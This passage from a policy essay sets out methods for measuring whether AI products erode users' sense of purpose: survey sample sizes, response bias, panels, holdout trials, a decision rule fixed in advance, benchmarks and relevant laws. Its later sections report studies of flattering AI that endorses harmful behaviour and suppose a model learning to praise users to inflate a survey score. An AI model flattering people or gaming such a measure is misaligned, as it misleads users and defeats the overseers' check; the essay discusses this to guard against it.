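where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier sample-size formula. Single questions are noisy, so if their reliability is .5, a change of 0.05 SD in the answers means a change of about 0.07 SD in purpose itself. That is still below the 0.10 SD limit for a negligible change. The survey can also show whether satisfaction held to within 0.10 SD, which takes about 1,710 answers a quarter.

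The company may want to add questions about autonomy and competence in rotation. If each person answers two of the four questions, each question gets 3,250 answers and the smallest detectable change rises to 0.07 SD. Inviting more people would make up for this, and few would mind. If 0.1% of weekly users are invited each week, the average weekly user would see an invitation about once in 19 years.

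If users' sense of purpose fell by 0.10 SD a year, it would fall by only 0.025 SD a quarter, so the company should compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which also removes seasonal effects. The company should report long-standing and new users separately, because a growing product always has many users whose sense of purpose has not had time to fall.

Averages can also hide large losses among a few people. Ruth's presence-of-meaning score fell by 1.8 SD, which would be about 1.35 SD on a single question with a reliability of .5. The survey would probably detect losses like hers only if at least about one user in 27 had them. Tracking the share of people who choose the lowest answers would help reveal such losses.

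### When the answers change but the users don't

A fall of 0.05 SD could also come from a change in who answers the survey. Suppose half the users are heavy users, whose purpose scores average 0.25 SD below the overall mean, and half are light users, whose scores average 0.25 SD above it. In the spring, the survey appears when people open the app. In the summer, a designer moves it to the end of long conversations, where more heavy users see it.

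| Each week | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who answer, out of 5,000 invited | 250 | 300 |
| Light users who answer, out of 5,000 invited | 250 | 200 |
| Total answers | 500 | 500 |
| Average purpose | 0 | −0.05 SD |

Nobody's sense of purpose has changed, and the overall response rate is still 5%, so nothing on the company's dashboard looks wrong. The company can correct the average by weighting the answers, because it knows how much everyone uses the product. Counting each heavy user's answer as 0.83 of an answer and each light user's as 1.25 restores the average to 0.

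Comparisons of averages over time also need to account for users' ages. 虎嗅网 reports that 89% of Anthropic's interviewees aged 55 and over had a positive attitude to AI, compared with 75% of those aged 18 to 24. An influx of students in September could therefore lower an average like this even if no individual user's attitude changed.

Weighting fails when people's sense of purpose affects whether they answer. If the response rate rose to 5.3% among the half of users with less purpose and fell to 4.7% among the other half, the measured average would again fall by about 0.05 SD, and the company couldn't find the cause in its logs. The best check is to survey a random sample of users once a year, with payment and reminders, which should bring in many people who ignore pop-ups. Detecting a 0.05 SD change would take about 6,300 answers each year, which would cost $63,000 at $10 each.

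### A panel, holdout groups and a trial

The product survey questions different people each week and can't show what caused a change. Three other methods can fill some of these gaps.

| Method | Main cost | What it detects | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product survey | Staff time | Changes in the average active user | Three months to a year | Causes, and people who have left |
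| Panel | About $75,000 a year in payments | Whose scores change, and after what kind of use | Six months to a year | Unmeasured causes, and people who won't share their data |
| Holdout group | Income from the withheld feature | The effect of one feature | One to twelve months | The effect of the product as a whole |
| Abstention trial | At least $384,000 in payments | The effect of going without AI | About six months | People who can't stop, and losses that take years to reverse |

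For the panel, the company could recruit 3,000 people as they sign up and pay them $5 for each of five quarterly surveys, using the full 27-item questionnaire. If 90% of those remaining answer each follow-up, about 1,970 would complete the year. The company could then detect a difference of about 0.12 SD between the heaviest and lightest thirds of users in how their sense of purpose changed. With participants' consent, it could also link their answers to their usage logs to test, for instance, whether handing over decisions comes before a loss of autonomy. It should keep paying people for surveys after they cancel their subscriptions.

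A company could test whether a feature affects users' sense of purpose by withholding it from a randomly chosen holdout group and asking users with and without it the same questions about purpose. Companies already use holdout groups to test whether a feature increases use, so adding these questions would take little extra work. The most important features to test are memory, voice and proactive messages (those the AI sends without being asked), because each could make a companion harder to stop using. The holdout for memory should last at least a year, since the effect of memory may grow as the AI learns more about someone.

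As with the free subscriptions described earlier, the company may need a large sample if few people use what they are offered. If voice lowers purpose by 0.10 SD among the 30% who use it, detecting the average difference between the groups takes about 17,400 answers per group. At a 5% response rate, the company would have to invite nearly 350,000 people per group.

The company must also send the survey to everyone it originally assigned to a group, including people who have stopped using the product. Suppose proactive messages bring back lonely users who would otherwise have left. If the company surveyed only active users, the group that received messages would include more lonely people, and the messages could seem to lower purpose when they had only kept those people in the sample.

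The last method is the three-month abstention trial described earlier, which an outside team should run every few years. The company could suspend access to its own product on every device, which a browser extension can't do, but it couldn't block rivals' apps. In Anthropic's March survey, 69% of people thought they could easily go a day without AI, according to 虎嗅网. The rest would be harder to recruit, but their results may be the most informative.

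### A rule fixed in advance

A company that sees a fall in users' sense of purpose can always find a harmless explanation, so it should decide beforehand how it will respond. The thresholds in this table are a proposal.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| In the weighted product survey, purpose is significantly lower than a year earlier in two consecutive quarters | Check the panel and the paid sample within a month |
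| In the panel, purpose falls by at least 0.10 SD more among heavy users than light users, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Start a holdout or abstention trial within three months |
| In a randomised comparison, a feature lowers purpose by at least 0.10 SD, and the interval excludes zero | Switch the feature off by default or redesign it, then test it again |
| In a randomised comparison, the interval rules out a fall of 0.10 SD | End the holdout and publish the result |

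If the result falls in between, the comparison would continue with more people. Requiring a significant fall in two consecutive quarters greatly reduces false alarms. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a significant fall in at least one quarter of the year about 10% of the time, but in both quarters of any given consecutive pair only about once in 1,600 times. But the rule would catch a fall of 0.05 SD only 64% of the time, compared with about 96% for a fall of 0.07 SD.

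The rule applies even if satisfaction also falls, because a product that lowered both satisfaction and sense of purpose would be worse than one that lowered only purpose. Satisfaction still helps in interpreting the result, and the company should check whether people welcome the change in their aims before it redesigns anything.

The threshold of 0.10 SD is a compromise. An average fall of that size could mean that everyone lost a little, or that one user in 18 (more than 500,000 of the 10 million) lost as much as Ruth. The company should check how the losses are spread before it decides how urgent they are. It should also publish the rule and give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth.

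### What companies measure now

No large AI company appears to publish a repeated measure of its users' sense of purpose. OpenAI has come close to accepting the need for one. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts less emphasis on time spent and clicks than on whether people leave "having done what you came for." The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Ruth would count as a success on both measures, because she gets her report every month and comes back for the next one.

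OpenAI announced several changes to ChatGPT at the same time. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI wanted it to help people think through a question such as whether to leave a partner, rather than answer it for them. The second change directly addresses self-direction, and comparing users who received it with a holdout group who didn't could have shown whether it led people to make more decisions of their own.

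OpenAI's other measures concern use and output. The company publishes recurring figures, called Signals, on how people of different ages and regions use ChatGPT and for what tasks. *A scorecard for the AI age* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes that businesses judge AI by "work accomplished". Ruth's assistant is a success by that standard because the reports go out on time.

Besides its survey of Claude users, which it calls an early attempt at a big question, Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 on how people think AI is changing their work and opportunities, described in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also started a survey series on public attitudes. In the first wave, which reached nearly 52,000 Americans, 56% said they feared cognitive dependency, second only to losing jobs. This measures fear rather than actual loss, but a series like this could include people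 who never use AI. Adding the "worthwhile" question and one about AI use would make it a good source of comparisons.

Google and Microsoft have published less about how their users' lives are going. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a risk to its safety framework called harmful manipulation, which concerns what a model could do to people's beliefs and behaviour. In a report that year, Microsoft analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations by topic and time of day. Character.AI, which makes companions, has introduced reminders about time spent and barred under-18s from open-ended chat. These measures limit how much people use the product but don't show how it affects them.

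### Letting outside researchers in

Outside researchers have less reason to avoid unwelcome questions, and Anthropic has given some of them access to its data. In August 2026 it reported on a pilot with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers were free to publish unflattering findings, and Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude.

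The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work in more than half of the conversations. This means work that affects others or is hard to undo, such as choosing which tenants get a new boiler. The Oxford group's early results suggest that people seemed satisfied when Claude simply helped, and became more intellectually engaged when it behaved eccentrically. If this holds up, a company that optimised for satisfied conversations could end up with less engaged users. But Claude inferred these states from the text, and nobody asked the users. METR studied how much time coding agents save, which is little evidence about users' sense of purpose.

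The access researchers had in the pilot also fell far short of a panel. Anthropic says in its appendix that they saw only totals and summaries, and that it left out business accounts. If the housing association pays for Ruth's assistant, her reports would not appear in the data. Each study drew a fresh sample from one period, so researchers couldn't follow anyone over time. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis if it supported studies that tracked the same users.

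Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Anthropic kept the final say over what it shared. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. It describes the process as slow and resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February and the first results appeared in August, so this arrangement is still too slow for a quarterly survey.

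In a linked panel, an outside group could hold the survey answers, and the company would supply only short summaries for people who had agreed, such as weekly hours and the share of tasks they delegated. A code would link the two sets of data without showing the company anyone's answers or the researchers anyone's chats.

### Tests that score the model

Before releasing a model, a company can test whether its replies seem likely to support flourishing. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, has more than 1,200 questions about seven areas of life, including meaning and purpose. Other language models grade the open-ended answers. HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published the same year, measures something closer to self-direction, including whether a model encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user.

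Tests like these are fast and cheap enough to run on every new version of a model. A test for flattery might have kept OpenAI from releasing the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. But these tests measure only the model's replies, and whether a reply helps depends on who receives it and what she does next. A worked solution may teach a beginner something but deprive an expert of practice she needs. The tests could also miss the harm to Ruth, who asks her assistant for a repairs report and never about the meaning of life. The model could score perfectly on every question about purpose while taking over the part of her job that gave her a sense of purpose.

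Large differences in replies can also have little effect on people. In the month-long trial with British adults, making a chatbot much warmer hardly changed users' emotional health. A benchmark's scores therefore need to be checked against what users report. The company could randomly give half of a large group a version that scores higher and see, after six months, whether those people report more purpose or autonomy than the rest. Until someone has done this, a high score is a reasonable condition for releasing a model but poor evidence of how its users are doing. The MIT Media Lab survey does measure how people are doing, but it can't show which model's behaviour made the difference.

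### When the answers become a target

Social media companies have tried to replace clicks with a better measure. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, adopted the phrase "time well spent" from the company's critics and said the news feed would favour meaningful interactions between people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and reported that showing fewer viral videos had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. Facebook later asked people which posts were worth their time and used the answers to predict what else they would value.

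Surveys cover few posts, however, and Facebook had to rank every post in the feed, so it relied mostly on users' behaviour. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that a like counted for one point and a substantial comment for 30. People also write substantial comments when they are angry, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because the feed rewarded it.

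In another experiment, which relied more closely on what people said, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to demote those that people would call bad. Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in 2020 that this worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then chose a weaker version that left more of the bad posts in place and didn't reduce visits. Facebook had not decided beforehand how much use it would give up for a better result.

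AI companies face the same pressure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California bill *SB 1119* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed harmful, deceptive or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to repair a conflict, but they trusted such systems more and wanted to use them again.

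An AI could also raise a purpose score more directly than a news feed, because it talks to the people who answer the survey. A model trained to increase agreement with "I feel capable at what I do" might learn to tell Ruth how capable she is, which is easier than helping her learn about boilers. The company should therefore keep the scores out of training and staff bonuses, and use them only to check the result. An outside group could send some surveys by email and keep a few questions secret from the company. Scores on short unaided tasks are harder to inflate with praise.

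### Consent, minors and rival products

Some people will object to having their private conversations linked to their survey answers about purpose in life, so the company should ask for consent to this separately from its terms of service. Employers who pay for accounts should never see the answers. In 2014 Facebook drew wide criticism after researchers reported that they had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds for a week without asking for their specific consent. An experiment that withholds a new feature is milder than Facebook's, but one that sends proactive messages to lonely people to find out whether the messages harm them is not, and it should require informed consent and an ethics review.

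Minors are harder to study than adults but may matter most, because the youngest adults in Anthropic's survey reported the steepest fall in capability. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Both parts of the joint study by OpenAI and MIT excluded people who said they were under 18. Requiring parental consent protects children but leaves out those whose parents don't know they use a companion, and children may answer differently if a parent can see the account. Privacy rules can also remove evidence. The June 2026 version of SB 1119 would require companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default, so a company could study habits over time only with a parent's permission or from totals calculated before deletion.

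Many people use several AIs. Suppose a company withholds memory from some users, and 40% of them get the same feature from a rival. A true effect of 0.10 SD would then be measured as 0.06 SD, and the study would need 2.8 times as many people to detect it. Every survey should therefore ask about all the AIs a person uses. Companies could learn more by having an independent body run a shared panel, since no single company can see how someone divides their time between one company's assistant and another's companion.

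A company that measures harm creates evidence that others can use against it in court, so it may prefer not to measure it. Publishing the rule in advance makes it more awkward to stop measuring later, but the company can still end a voluntary programme whenever the results become inconvenient.

### What the law requires

American law does not yet require companies to measure purpose, and the closest duties concern suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to report annually, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law does not mention loneliness, autonomy or purpose. The referral count will be hard to interpret because it rises with user numbers and better detection as well as with distress.

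The law also excludes bots used only for productivity or a business's operations. It would cover Ruth's companion but probably not her work assistant, although her loss began at work. Laws that focus on emotional conversations miss most of what people do with AI. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

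SB 1119 would go further for children. The June version would require companies to assess risks to children using data from actual use, submit to yearly independent audits, and stop their chatbots from flattering children so much that it impairs the children's autonomy or decisions. Qualified researchers could study anonymised audit data. These requirements come closest to a duty to measure effects on users, but they cover only severe psychological harm, which might not include a gradual loss of purpose. The bill has passed the Legislature and gone to the governor, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

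In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor" harm to children and teenagers. The orders require companies to describe what they do, so a company that measures nothing can report that. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, reported in June that the agency's findings were still to come. The FTC's chairman told MLex (2026) that he had kept the list of companies short so that the report would appear before the industry had changed beyond recognition. The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over potential AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

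MLex reports that at least seven states restrict how chatbots interact with minors. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, makes a broader proposal to require transparency from companies, both to build up evidence and to allow independent oversight. A law of that kind could require large AI companies to survey a random sample of adult users each year, using a few published questions about purpose, autonomy and life satisfaction, and to give the answers to an independent body. It should not set a target score, since that would give companies a reason to train their models to raise the score.
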